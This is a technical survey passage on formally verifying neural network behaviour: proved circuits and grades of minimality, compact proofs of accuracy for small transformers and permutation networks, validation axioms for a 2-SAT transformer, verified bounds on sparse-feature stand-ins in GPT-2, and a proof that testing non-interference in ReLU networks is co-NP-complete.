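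*COOL-MC* also reports a test that reduced the condition rating of the first bridge from ten levels to three. The probability of failure stayed at about 3.5%, even though this rating was the most influential of the three bridge conditions when ranked by gradient. Inspectors could therefore use a coarser scale for that bridge without making this policy less safe in the model. The test does not show that they could stop inspecting the bridge, because the policy still received a rough rating.

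## Vision networks: which neurons and filters produce a behaviour?

Analysts can test a network's internal components the same way they test its inputs, by removing one and checking whether the recomputed output changes. The component may be a neuron or one of the small filters that a convolutional network applies across an image. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain how networks compute their outputs, use these tests to find circuits, which are subsets of a network's components that supposedly produce a given behaviour on their own.

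### Circuits, patching and the gaps between samples

Researchers test a circuit by patching, which means running the network with the values of all components outside the circuit replaced. They may set those components to zero, to their average values, or to the values they have on another input. If the output barely changes, the circuit is faithful to the network. Zero patching has the same weakness as fixing a controller's input at 0, because a component may never output 0 in normal use.

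Most researchers test faithfulness on a finite set of examples. Consider a network with one input and two components:

f(x) = x + 20 · ReLU(x − 0.5)

At x = 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, the ReLU outputs 0, so a circuit without it passes all three tests. At x = 0.51, the ReLU adds 0.2 to the network's output, so the circuit is wrong by 0.2. Testing more samples reduces the risk of missing such a failure but cannot eliminate it.

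Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace the samples with a verifier. Let f_G(z) be the full network's output for input z, and f_C(z | a) the output when only the circuit C computes normally and the components outside it have the values a. The analyst chooses an input region Z, usually small neighbourhoods around a few images, and a tolerance δ. A circuit is input-robust if it stays close to the network throughout the region, with a fixed patch such as zero:

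for all z in Z: |f_C(z | a) − f_G(z)| ≤ δ

In the example, the circuit without the ReLU is input-robust over the region from 0.49 to 0.51 for δ = 0.2, but not for δ = 0.1.

A circuit is patching-robust if it tolerates every patch that the network could produce in the region. Here the image x stays fixed, and a(z) stands for the values that the outside components take when the full network processes z:

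for all z in Z: |f_C(x | a(z)) − f_G(x)| ≤ δ

With several reference images, the condition must hold for each. The condition is easy to satisfy when the region Z is very small. If Z contains only x itself, patching changes nothing and even an empty circuit passes.

### Joining the network to its circuit

Both properties compare two computations, so Hadad and colleagues adapt the two-copy encoding. For input robustness, they join the full network to a copy of the circuit and feed both the same input. In the copy, they fix the components outside the circuit at constant values. The verifier then bounds the difference between the two outputs.

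For patching robustness, the full network receives z and the circuit receives x. Extra connections pass the network's values for components outside the circuit into the circuit, and the verifier compares the circuit's output with the precomputed f_G(x). To check both properties at once, the encoding uses three copies. The first supplies the patches, the second supplies the correct output, and the third is the circuit.

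The greedy search for a small circuit works like the deletion algorithm for pixels. It starts with every component in the circuit and tests each one once, from the last layer to the first. It removes a component only if the verifier proves that the circuit still has the required property with that component patched too.

One pass with an exact verifier gives a minimal set of pixels, but it may not give a minimal circuit, because components can cancel each other. Hadad and colleagues prove this with a network that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x for inputs from 0 to 1. Suppose the circuit must match the network exactly under zero patching. Removing any one of the three terms changes the output, so the search keeps all three. But removing both ReLUs at once leaves x, which is the correct output.

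### Four grades of minimality

Such cases are why Hadad and colleagues distinguish four grades of minimality. They illustrate them with a network of six components that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1. It combines the components with XOR (written ⊕), which gives 1 when an odd number of its arguments are 1:

- v1 = x2
- v2 = v3 = x1
- v4 = v5 = x1 ⊕ x2
- v6 = x2 ⊕ x2 = 0

The duplicates cancel, so the network outputs x2. A circuit is faithful if it also outputs x2 for all four possible inputs.

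| Grade | What must break the circuit | Example | What could still go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular component | All six | v6, which is always 0 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component | {v1, v2, v3} | v2 and v3 together |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any component or group | {v2, v4} | Nothing, but {v1} is smaller |
| Minimum ("cardinally minimal") | Every smaller circuit in the network fails | {v1} | Nothing |

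Hadad and colleagues give {v1, v2, v3, v4, v5} as their example of a quasi-minimal circuit, but it is also locally minimal, because removing any one of the five breaks it. The full set of six shows the difference between the two grades, because it is quasi-minimal but not locally minimal.

Stronger grades of minimality need more queries. With 34 components, a binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit in about 6 queries, while the greedy pass takes 34. A component that cannot be removed early in the pass may become removable later, so finding a locally minimal circuit requires repeating the pass until no component can be removed, which takes up to 595 queries.

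### When one pass is enough

One greedy pass gives a subset-minimal circuit if faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Suppose the search returned a circuit C that contained a smaller faithful circuit. Some component of C is missing from the smaller circuit. When the search tested that component, the circuit without it still contained the smaller circuit, so it was faithful by monotonicity. The search would therefore have removed the component.

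Hadad and colleagues present conditions that make faithfulness monotonic. The circuit must be both input-robust over a region Z and patching-robust over a region Z′ that contains Z, with the two properties checked together. The possible component values in Z′ must also be "closed under concatenation". That is, if one input produces certain values in some components and another input produces certain values in others, a single input must produce both sets of values.

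A layered network can rarely meet this last condition, because the values in one layer determine those in the next. If every possible set of first-layer values could occur with every possible set of second-layer values, the second layer would have to be constant over the region. Hadad and colleagues don't report checking the condition in their experiments.

The condition matters even in the small network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x. If the patches come from another input z between 0 and 1, a circuit containing only the final x is faithful, because both patched ReLUs have the value z and cancel. Adding the first ReLU breaks this circuit, because the output becomes x − z + x, which is wrong unless z equals x. The greedy search would again keep all three components.

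A stricter test would restore monotonicity by letting each outside component vary independently over a range computed with interval arithmetic. Any value that an added component could compute would then lie in the range already tested for the smaller circuit. The resulting circuits would probably be larger, since the test would include combinations of values that never occur.

### Working back from what breaks the circuit

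Trying every subset of components to find a minimum circuit quickly becomes impossible, so Hadad and colleagues use minimum hitting sets. The search for the readings that determined a robot's actions used the same method. A blocking set is a group of components whose joint removal breaks the full network's behaviour. If faithfulness is monotonic, every faithful circuit contains at least one member of every blocking set, and a smallest set that does so, called a minimum hitting set, is a minimum circuit.

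The algorithm tests single components, then pairs, then larger groups, skipping any group that contains a known blocking set. These tests are independent, so they can run in parallel. After each group size, the algorithm computes a minimum hitting set of the blocking sets found so far and checks whether it is a faithful circuit. If so, it is a minimum circuit. If not, any faithful circuit must still be at least as large as the hitting set.

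Both conclusions depend on monotonicity, which the XOR network lacks. Removing any one of v1 to v5 breaks the full network, so the minimum hitting set contains all five. These five form a faithful circuit, so the algorithm would return them as the minimum even though v1 alone is enough.

### What proof adds, and what it costs

Hadad and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on four image networks. Each circuit had to work for three correctly processed images at once. For classifiers, the three images were of the same class, and the tolerance applied only to the correct class's score. The components were neurons in the dense digit network and filters in the other three networks, one of which was for the taxiway dataset TaxiNet. The digit network's layers add up to 34 neurons, including its ten outputs, although one of the paper's tables lists 31.

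The next table compares two versions of the greedy search with zero patching. One tests a circuit only on the three images, and the other requires a proof for the neighbourhoods around them. "Robust" is the share of sampled circuits that the verifier later found robust in those neighbourhoods, excluding cases where it timed out.

| Network | Components | Sampled: size | Robust | Time | Proved: size | Time |
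|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 34 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 0.3 s | 15.8 | 612 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 0.2 s | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 0.1 s | 29.6 | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 6.8 | 180 s |

The proved circuits are all robust because the search removes a component only after the verifier has proved that the circuit stays robust without it. The informative results are therefore the circuits' size and the time needed to find them. For digits, the guarantee requires about three extra neurons and roughly 2,000 times as much computation. For traffic signs, it requires less than one extra filter on average. The circuits are not guaranteed to be subset-minimal, because zero patching doesn't guarantee that faithfulness is monotonic. The search also keeps any component whose query times out, even if the circuit doesn't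 need it.

The sampled version is a weak baseline because it uses only three images. Testing random variations or running an adversarial attack at each step would probably find many of the failures in far less time than a proof, though without a guarantee.

Its failure rate also rises with the size of the neighbourhood. When each pixel of a digit could change by 0.005, 46% of the sampled circuits were robust. At 0.01, the value in the table, 19.2% were robust, and at 0.05 none were. The proved circuits grew from 14.5 to 28.8 neurons over this range. At the largest setting they contained most of the network, so they gave little information about which neurons mattered.

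The next table shows the results for patching robustness. The zero and mean versions search with one fixed patch, while the proved version covers all patches from the neighbourhood.

| Network | Zero: size, robust | Mean: size, robust | Proved: size | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 20.0, 58.0% | 19.2, 55.7% | 17.0 | 715 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 65.1, 46.4% | 64.1, 33.3% | 65.6 | 5,409 s |
| Traffic signs | 32.7, 38.0% | 33.4, 40.5% | 34.3 | 2,907 s |
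| TaxiNet | 5.8, 57.1% | 5.4, 63.3% | 5.4 | 176 s |

For digits, the proved circuits are smaller than those from zero or mean patching. This is not very surprising, because patches from nearly identical images change the components outside the circuit only slightly, while setting those components to zero can change them a lot. When Hadad and colleagues halved the neighbourhood to 0.005, the proved circuits shrank from 17.0 to 11.3 neurons. The small size of a patching-robust circuit may therefore be due more to a small neighbourhood than to a simple mechanism.

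The CIFAR-10 circuits keep about 66 of the 72 filters, partly because the tolerance was only 0.1, compared with 2.0 in the test of input robustness. The percentages exclude the 31% of CIFAR-10 robustness checks on which the verifier ran out of time.

Hadad and colleagues tested the hitting-set method on 50 individual digit images, requiring both kinds of robustness. They checked groups of up to three neurons, which took thousands of queries per image even though the network was small. Every greedy circuit was at least as large as the lower bound from the hitting sets, and some matched it exactly. Some hitting sets also passed as circuits. These results fit the theory, but unless faithfulness was monotonic in these networks, they don't prove that any circuit is the smallest possible. Hadad and colleagues excluded one case in which the search returned an empty circuit.

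### Which ReLUs settle the runway advice

A circuit specifies which components must keep computing. Urban asks instead which ReLUs only have to stay active or inactive for the network's decision to hold. With all six inputs of the runway network at 0, the advice is to land. Two units in the first layer then have opposite states:

A = ReLU(2.03 · speed − 2.10 · slope + … + 1.62), which is active

B = ReLU(2.12 · speed − 1.65 · slope + … − 0.83), which is inactive

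The dots stand for the other four inputs, whose weights are all below 0.13. Urban finds that {A, B} is a sufficient set of ReLUs. As long as A stays active and B inactive, the advice is to land for every input in the region, whatever the other ten ReLUs do.

A sufficient set of inputs fixes the value of each of its inputs, but a set of ReLUs shows how inputs act together. With the other four inputs at 0, B stays inactive up to a scaled speed of almost 0 when slope is −0.5, 0.39 when slope is 0, and 0.78 when slope is 0.5. Separate limits on speed and slope could not express this trade-off. Urban also highlights a link between speed and weight, but the variable she marks is temperature in her own list of inputs, and it has little effect on either unit.

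The printed weights show that B alone is sufficient, which is a stronger conclusion than Urban's. If B is inactive, A cannot exceed 3.04 and the third unit in that layer cannot exceed 5.03. Linear bounds through the remaining layers then show that the braking distance stays below 1,553, short of the 1,864 at which the advice changes. An exact analysis could therefore drop A from the set. Loose bounds may explain why A stayed in the set, as they did for speed and slope in the sufficient sets of inputs.

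*Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea to speed up proofs. The method fixes selected ReLUs in the states they have for one input, then uses a logic solver to derive a condition on the inputs that guarantees the class. The condition can relate several inputs to each other, as B relates speed to slope. Fixing ReLUs let the solver finish some problems that otherwise timed out, but it can also narrow the set of inputs that the condition covers. The conditions are large and complex, so people need further tools to visualise them.

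The tool in *Prophecy* (2025) records which neurons are on or off for many inputs and learns rules that use these on/off patterns to predict a property of the output, such as a particular class. A verifier can then check whether a rule holds for all inputs that match its pattern.

### Meaning, tolerance and the choice of examples

A proof that a circuit reproduces an output doesn't explain what the circuit's components represent. In one example from Hadad and colleagues, a photograph of a bird, the proved circuit contains a first-layer filter that the sampled one lacks. This filter responds strongly to the area below the bird, where most of the disturbance lies, so it may help to stabilise the circuit. That interpretation comes from pictures of the filter's activity, and the verifier has not checked it. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) tries to reduce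 this problem by computing sufficient sets for networks that compare images with learned prototypes. The sets contain these internal features instead of pixels, which may make them easier to interpret, but someone still has to decide what each prototype stands for.

The circuit also depends on how the analyst defines the behaviour. For the same digit network and neighbourhood, the proved circuits averaged 15.8 neurons when the correct class's score could differ by up to 2, 22.0 when it could differ by up to 0.5, and 28.1 when all ten scores had to stay within 4. They averaged 12.0 when the circuit only had to preserve half of the correct class's lead over the runner-up. Limiting the change in one score doesn't guarantee that the circuit chooses the same class, since another score may rise above it.

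The choice of example images is another source of variation. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) addresses it with a statistical guarantee. The method repeatedly deletes random examples from a dataset, runs any circuit-finding algorithm on the rest, and counts how often each component appears. It accepts or rejects a component only if the runs agree often enough, and otherwise abstains. If each run deletes 90% of the examples on average and the method requires more than 90% agreement, the decision to accept or reject a component would stay the same after any four additions, deletions or replacements in the dataset, at a chosen level of confidence.

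The method needs no verifier, so it works on much larger models, including a vision transformer and GPT-2 Small. Its circuits were often smaller and more accurate on unfamiliar images than those the same algorithms found without it. But the guarantee covers only which components belong to the circuit, and a stable circuit may still behave differently from the network on untested inputs.

### Towards language models

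Verifiers cannot yet prove that a circuit produces a given behaviour in an unmodified large language model. Attention multiplies together quantities that each vary with the input, and these products are much harder to bound than the weighted sums in a ReLU network. Current work on verifying transformers, such as *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026), mainly checks whether a model's answer stays the same when the numbers representing a sentence's words change slightly.

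Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, got further by first removing the normalisation layers from a model the size of GPT-2. Somani then looked for circuits that choose a single or double closing quotation mark to match the opening one, and tested them on new prompts. A circuit with 17 connections, chosen using 768 prompts, failed on one of 512 new ones. For a similar task with brackets, the circuit that passed every new prompt contained all 144 of the model's attention heads, the units that move information between words.

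Somani then replaced attention heads in the quotation circuit with short programs that select words by identity and position. After some retraining of only those heads, a circuit with three connections gave the right answer on all 1,280 chosen prompts. Its answers also stayed correct under every small change, up to a set size, to the internal values just before the output. The complete check took 67 seconds. Running the circuit on each prompt would also have confirmed the 1,280 answers, so the proof mainly adds the guarantee about small changes.

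The proof applies only to the altered model and those prompts. Before the replacement, Somani removed the two selected attention heads from the model, and it still answered 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts correctly. Another route through the model could therefore produce most of the correct answers without those heads, and the altered model would still contain it.

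## Small transformers: proofs from an account of the learned algorithm

Hadad and colleagues can prove that a circuit reproduces a network's output without knowing what the circuit computes. Knowing the algorithm might make it possible to prove more with less computation. A programmer, for example, can show that a sorting program works on every list by reasoning about its method instead of testing each list. Several groups have tried this with small trained networks. They work out the learned algorithm by experiment, then use their account of it to shorten a proof.

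### The largest of four numbers

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. (This is Jason Gross, not the Dennis Gross of the controller studies.) Each model has one layer, one attention head and about 8,300 weights. The model gives its answer at the last position, where the causal mask blocks none of the inputs, so all four numbers have a path to the answer.

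The models attend more to larger numbers and copy what they attend to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4. In an input of four numbers, a 60 therefore gets about 53% of the attention if the other three are 59, and 93% if they are 57. The order of the numbers hardly matters. When the researchers removed the part of the attention scores that depends on position, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%.

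Gross and colleagues then set out to prove a lower bound on accuracy over all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) sequences. Each proof combines a program that computes a bound from the weights with a general argument that, for any model of this design, the bound never exceeds the model's accuracy. The bound therefore holds even if the account of the algorithm is wrong, though it may be weaker. They measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

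| Proof | Operations | Average accuracy bound |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging step | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, with the cheapest treatment of attention | 2²¹ | 31.6% |

The brute-force proof runs the model on every sequence, so each extra number in the input multiplies the work by at least 64. The estimate of 2⁴⁷ operations for this proof is about 8 million operations per sequence, which seems high for such a small model. Even if the estimate is a thousand times too high, the cubic proof is still thousands of times shorter than the brute-force one.

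The cubic proof checks only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. To cover (20, 50, 10, 30), it checks sequences such as (20, 50, 20, 30) and (10, 50, 10, 30). Attention forms a weighted average, so mixing 10s and 20s cannot favour a wrong answer more than the worse unmixed case does. The number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, however many numbers the input contains.

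The sub-cubic proofs avoid analyzing three numbers together. They group all numbers well below the largest and assume the worst member of that group. They also find the worst case for different parts of the model separately, which brings back the dependency problem from interval arithmetic. Gross and colleagues reduce the loss of precision by moving the average of one part into the other before taking minimums, which raises the bound from 34.9% to 70.2%.

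The sub-cubic program obtains its accuracy bound by counting the sequences covered by statements about influence. One such statement might be that the model outputs 60 whenever one position holds 60, the last holds 30, and the other two hold any numbers up to 56. Within that range, the other two numbers do not influence the output. The positions holding 60 and 30 therefore form a sufficient set, which the program finds without running the model on the 3,249 combinations of the other two.

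### Errors that cancel in the network but not in the proof

An account of an algorithm never matches the weights exactly, so a proof has to bound whatever the account leaves out. Suppose 100 leftover terms, each between −0.05 and 0.05, are added to a score. If fifty of them are 0.05 and fifty are −0.049, they nearly cancel, totaling 0.05. A proof that uses only the limit on each term must allow for a total of 100 × 0.05 = 5. If the right answer leads by 1, the leftover terms cannot change it, but the proof fails because its bound of 5 exceeds the lead. Adding up the actual terms would solve the problem, but the shorter proof was supposed to avoid that computation.

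Gross and colleagues had this problem when they tried to simplify attention. A single pattern, in which larger numbers get more attention whatever the last number is, accounts for nearly all the attention scores. It is about 600 times stronger than the next pattern. The rest is mainly a product of four matrices whose entries look like random noise.

In the model examined most closely, this remainder changes the difference between two numbers' attention scores by less than 1.85. Raising a number by 1 changes its score by about 7, so the remainder is harmless. But computing the 1.85 figure requires multiplying out the matrices. The program can prove a limit of 7.94 if it combines some of them first, or about 43 if it bounds each one separately. Two methods that need less computation, with running time proportional to the number of weights, give limits of 97 and 2,732.

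With a limit of 97, the proof can rely on the largest number getting more attention only if the others are at least 14 lower. Only about 40% of sequences meet that condition, which helps explain why the bound in the last row of the table is so low. The treatment meant to reduce computation also saves almost none in these models, because the program still has to multiply out the weights that copy numbers to the output.

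More layers would make this worse, because each layer could amplify the worst-case error allowed by the one before. Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel. If so, even a complete account of what a network does may not yield a short proof.

### Combining permutations

Another way to check an account is to see whether it yields a good bound. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) applies this check to networks that learn to combine permutations of five objects. A permutation is a reordering, and five objects have 120 of them. The network receives two permutations, x and y, and must output the single permutation z that has the same effect as the two together. It is simpler than a transformer, with one hidden layer of ReLUs, and there are 14,400 possible input pairs.

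Wu and colleagues found that the weights contain small sets of points that the permutations shuffle among themselves. The main example is five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. Each pair of points b and b′ has a neuron, and together the neurons give z the score

f(z | x, y) = −Σ bᵀρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)b′ · ReLU(aᵀ(b − b′))

where ρ(g) is the matrix that moves the points as permutation g does, and a is a fixed direction. For the right answer, x⁻¹zy⁻¹ leaves every point where it is. The largest penalties would then come from pairs with b = b′, but the ReLU is 0 for those pairs. For a wrong answer, some of the large penalties can remain.

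The formula depends on x, y and z only through x⁻¹zy⁻¹, so every input pair is equivalent to every other. Similarly, for addition on a clock face, if the scores depend only on z − x − y, a network that is right for 0 + 0 is also right for 3 + 4. One run of an idealised network that follows the formula exactly therefore shows whether it is correct on all 14,400 inputs.

The program then bounds how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. If the right answer leads by 5 in the idealised network and the difference can reduce that lead by at most 3, the real network must also be right. In a permutation task, changing either input always changes the correct output, so proving 100% accuracy also proves that both inputs influence the answer at every point.

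Across 100 trained networks, the program took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking every input. It proved that 45 of the networks were at least 95% accurate, but it proved nothing for about half. Wu and colleagues examined the failures and found that many of these networks did not fit the account. In some, the direction a differed between neurons, and in others some pairs of points had no neuron.

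Wu and colleagues also built a proof from an earlier account, in which each neuron responds identically to all permutations in certain blocks, called cosets. The proof's bound was 0% for every network. The observation about cosets is correct, but it leaves too much about the weights unspecified, and the proof has to assume the worst case for the rest. The earlier researchers had supported their account by altering parts of the network and observing the effects. Wu and colleagues repeated those tests on a network that the coset account could not describe, and the results still supported the account, so the tests could not distinguish a correct account from an incorrect one.

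A good bound strongly supports an account, but a poor one is only weak evidence against it, because the researchers may have built a clumsy proof. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this applies to their own treatment of the coset account.

### Axioms for an account

A proof of accuracy does not show that the network goes through the same intermediate steps as the account. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) use ideas from abstract interpretation to test those steps. They treat the account as a program that runs alongside the network and require the two to agree after every step.

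The network works with vectors of numbers and the program with symbols, so the analyst has to supply translations in both directions. An abstraction function α turns a network state into a symbolic one, and a concretization function γ turns a symbolic state back into numbers. The axioms allow a share ε of failures on inputs drawn from a chosen distribution:

- **Prefix equivalence:** after the first i steps, the network's translated state equals the program's state.
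- **Component equivalence:** if the program starts step i from the network's own translated state, the two agree after that step.
- **Prefix replaceability:** if the program performs the first i steps and the network finishes from the translated result, the final answer stays the same.
- **Component replaceability:** the final answer stays the same if the program performs only step i.

The prefix versions are needed because errors can accumulate. Ten steps that each fail on a different 10% of inputs could together fail on every input. Palumbo and colleagues add two informal axioms about whether the program could be compiled back into a network with the same structure or even the same weights, but do not test them.

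The main example is a two-layer transformer that solves 2-SAT problems. A 2-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each with two conditions, such as "x₀ or x₁" and "x₁ or not x₂". The network must output whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause. The formulas had ten clauses and up to five variables, so each had at most 32 possible choices of values. The network was right on 99.76% of test formulas.

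The first layer works as a parser. It gathers each clause into the vector at the position of that clause's second condition. α translates this vector into a symbol by comparing it with a typical vector for every possible clause and picking the closest. The second layer tests the formula under different choices of values. Of its 512 hidden neurons, 34 matter, and each tends to become active when particular choices satisfy the formula. Activity in any of them pushes the answer towards "satisfiable". For this layer, α records which of the 34 neurons have a value above 0.5.

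Palumbo and colleagues tried two sets of rules for when a neuron is active. In the simple version, a neuron is active if any choice on its list satisfies the formula. The detailed version uses decision trees, in which a satisfying choice can also switch a neuron off. The table shows the upper limits on ε, at 95% confidence, for the axioms about prefixes.

| Steps up to | Program and network states differ | Replacement changes the answer |
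|---|---|---|
| Parsed clauses | 0.004% | 4.2% |
| Neuron states, simple rules | 30.9% | 0.3% |
| Neuron states, detailed rules | 18.2% | 1.3% |

The simple rules predict the neurons less accurately but preserve the answer more reliably. Several neurons can respond to the same formula and one active neuron is enough, so errors about individual neurons often don't change the answer. A test of the final answer alone would have ranked the less accurate description of the network's internal state higher.

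All these checks are statistical. The 0.004% figure comes from a test in which no clause was parsed wrongly, and is above zero only because an untested formula might still fail. Palumbo and colleagues also used a logic solver to check whether their rules handle every 2-SAT formula, but that check covers the program, not the network. Unlike in ordinary abstract interpretation, the symbolic result only has to be right for most inputs from one distribution. For example, the account implies that swapping the two conditions in a clause never changes the answer, but the tests don't prove this for the network.

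The researchers also tested a published account of a transformer that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113. For this account, ε was at most 0.034%, again with no failures in the test. The task has only 12,769 possible inputs, so checking all of them would have turned the estimate into a proof. The result depends on counting two internal states as equal if they have the same effect on later steps. When the researchers instead compared the values to one decimal place, ε for one step rose to 100%.

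### Noise, or part of the computation?

Researchers disagree about whether what such accounts leave out is noise around a clean algorithm or part of how the network computes its answers. If it is noise, more careful accounts and better bounds should extend these proofs to larger networks. Otherwise, a short account will always leave out something that matters.

The results for the permutation networks support the first view, since many of the failures had specific causes that a fuller account might include. The evidence from the 2-SAT network is more mixed. When Palumbo and colleagues translated an active neuron back into numbers, they had to give it a value of 2, well above the threshold of 0.5. Without this amplification, the replacement changed up to 25% of answers. The strength of a neuron's activity therefore seems to carry information that a record of "active" or "inactive" loses. In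 the transformers that find the largest number, a remainder that doesn't affect the answers can still make a proof fail, so a failed proof doesn't settle the question.

All these tasks have exact mathematical solutions, so the network had a compact algorithm to learn. Results on them are therefore weak evidence about language models. Somani found signs that training does not favour symbolic structure even in a model with about 8,000 weights. After Somani replaced attention heads with short programs and retrained the model, the model recovered its performance by routing information around the programs. When the training penalised this, the computation moved to a later attention head, which Somani also had to replace before the circuit could be verified.

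*AlgZoo*, published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in January 2026, shows how far the field is from complete accounts. It contains networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, trained on tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The post discusses three recurrent networks in detail, and the researchers fully understand the smallest but not the largest. ARC, which also funded the work of Gross and colleagues, argues that understanding networks with a few hundred weights probably has to become easy before anyone can fully understand a large language model.

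ARC also proposes judging an explanation by whether it lets us estimate a network's average performance by reasoning from its structure, without having to prove a worst case. ARC's *Competing with sampling* applies the same idea to a network's average output. This approach would avoid the problem of accumulated errors. If the 100 leftover terms in the earlier example have independent random signs, their total will usually be less than 1, and an estimate can use that fact. But the estimate is not a guarantee, because it could miss an input for which the errors all have the same sign.

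Researchers often study a language model through a stand-in that replaces or reconstructs part of it using many labeled features, only a few of which are active at a time. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) measure what a stand-in fails to reproduce by joining it to the part of the model it copies and using a verifier to bound the difference between their outputs. The bound holds over a region that covers the internal states that arise when synonyms replace words in a sentence. Ladner and Althoff construct this region separately for each layer because verifiers cannot yet propagate a set of sentences through a whole language model.

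In GPT-2, the gap grew in later layers. Both the verifier's upper bound and the differences found by searching for bad cases rose, so loose bounds are not the only cause. Replacing a single word with a synonym also changed which features were most active. Across five model families, roughly 8 to 16 of the 20 most active features stayed in the top 20 in the worst-affected layer.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves narrower statements about attention itself, without using stand-ins, such as which tokens receive the most attention throughout a small region of inputs. *Compact Proofs* and the circuit proofs of Hadad and colleagues offer guarantees about behaviour, but *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that both approaches still work only on small models.

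Training can reduce the remainder. Ladner and Althoff retrained the stand-in for one layer of GPT-2 with the verifier's bounds as part of the objective. This cut the proven limit on the gap by about 90% and left an average of only 14 features active. Even so, they could prove for only two or three of the top 20 features that the feature stays in the top 20 when synonyms replace words. Part of the instability comes from GPT-2 itself, which changes its next-token prediction in 21% of cases when a synonym replaces one word, and a faithful stand-in has to reproduce that instability.

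## Networks that encode logic formulas: why a general test is hard

Every exact method described so far slows down sharply as networks or input regions grow, and every fast one sometimes fails to rule out an influence that does not exist. Complexity theory gives strong reasons to doubt that any algorithm can avoid this trade-off. Logic formulas can be encoded as networks, so a fast exact test for influence would also solve a problem for which nobody knows a fast algorithm.

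### A network that counts satisfied clauses

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes every clause in a logic formula true. Each clause has three conditions, such as "a or b or not c". With n variables, there are 2ⁿ possible choices. Researchers have encoded such formulas as ReLU networks since 2017, when the paper on the verifier Reluplex did so to show that checking robustness is hard, according to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026).

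Wurm gives a version that also works for influence. Each variable a becomes an input z, where 1 means true and 0 means false, although the network accepts any real number. Four ReLUs measure how far z supports "a" and "not a":

p = 2·ReLU(z − ½) − 2·ReLU(z − 1)

q = 2·ReLU(½ − z) − 2·ReLU(−z)

The value p is 0 up to z = ½, rises to 1 at z = 1 and stays there. The value q is its mirror image, so p and q are never both positive. For each clause, the network adds the values of its three conditions to get a sum s, then caps the sum at 1:

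c = ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1)

The next node adds up all the clause values to give M. If every input is 0 or 1, M is the number of satisfied clauses. The final node, for a formula with m clauses, is

g = ReLU(M − (m − 1))

The smallest interesting case is the formula (a or a or a) and (not a or not a or not a), which no value of a can satisfy. It has two clauses, so g = ReLU(M − 1).

| Input z | First clause | Second clause | M | g |
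|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

At z = 0.75, for example, p is 0.5, so the first clause adds up to 1.5 and the cap reduces it to 1. The second clause is 0. For every z, at least one clause is 0, so M never exceeds 1 and g is always 0. The input is connected to the output through all ten ReLUs but has no influence on it.

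If the first clause is (a or b or b) instead, the formula is satisfiable, with a false and b true. The network then outputs 1 for those values, and flipping either input lowers the output to 0, so both inputs now influence the output.

The same holds for every formula. Wurm proves that M never exceeds the number of clauses satisfied after rounding each input to 0 or 1, so intermediate values cannot satisfy an unsatisfiable formula, and g is 0 everywhere for such a formula. If the formula is satisfiable, g is 1 at a satisfying choice and 0 when every input is ½. Some input therefore influences the output exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

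### What co-NP-complete means

A problem is in P if a computer can solve it in polynomial time, meaning at most some fixed power of the input's size. It is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. For 3-SAT, the certificate is a choice of values that makes the formula true. A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has such a certificate. It is co-NP-complete if it is in co-NP and every other problem in co-NP can be translated into it in polynomial time.

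Non-interference is in co-NP because a violation has a short certificate: an activation pattern for each of the two runs and an output that differs. With the patterns fixed, both runs are linear, so linear programming can find the two inputs. The formula network is used to show that the problem is also co-NP-hard. It has only 4n + 2m + 2 nodes besides the inputs, so a computer can build it in polynomial time. Wurm concludes that non-interference is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks. An exact polynomial-time test for all such networks exists only if P equals NP, which is an open question.

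If NP and co-NP differ, as most complexity theorists expect, the result also implies that some networks satisfy non-interference but have no short proof of it that a computer could check quickly. The verification competition plans to require independently checkable proofs, and for these networks the proof files would be enormous no matter how good the verifier is.

Wurm's proof treats all inputs as secret, but asking about a single input is just as hard. Take the network above and add one input t between 0 and 1:

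h = ReLU(g − t)

If the formula is unsatisfiable, g is 0 and h is 0 for every t. If it is satisfiable, then at a satisfying assignment, raising t from 0 to 1 lowers h from 1 to 0. So t influences h exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

### Monotonicity, fairness and circuits
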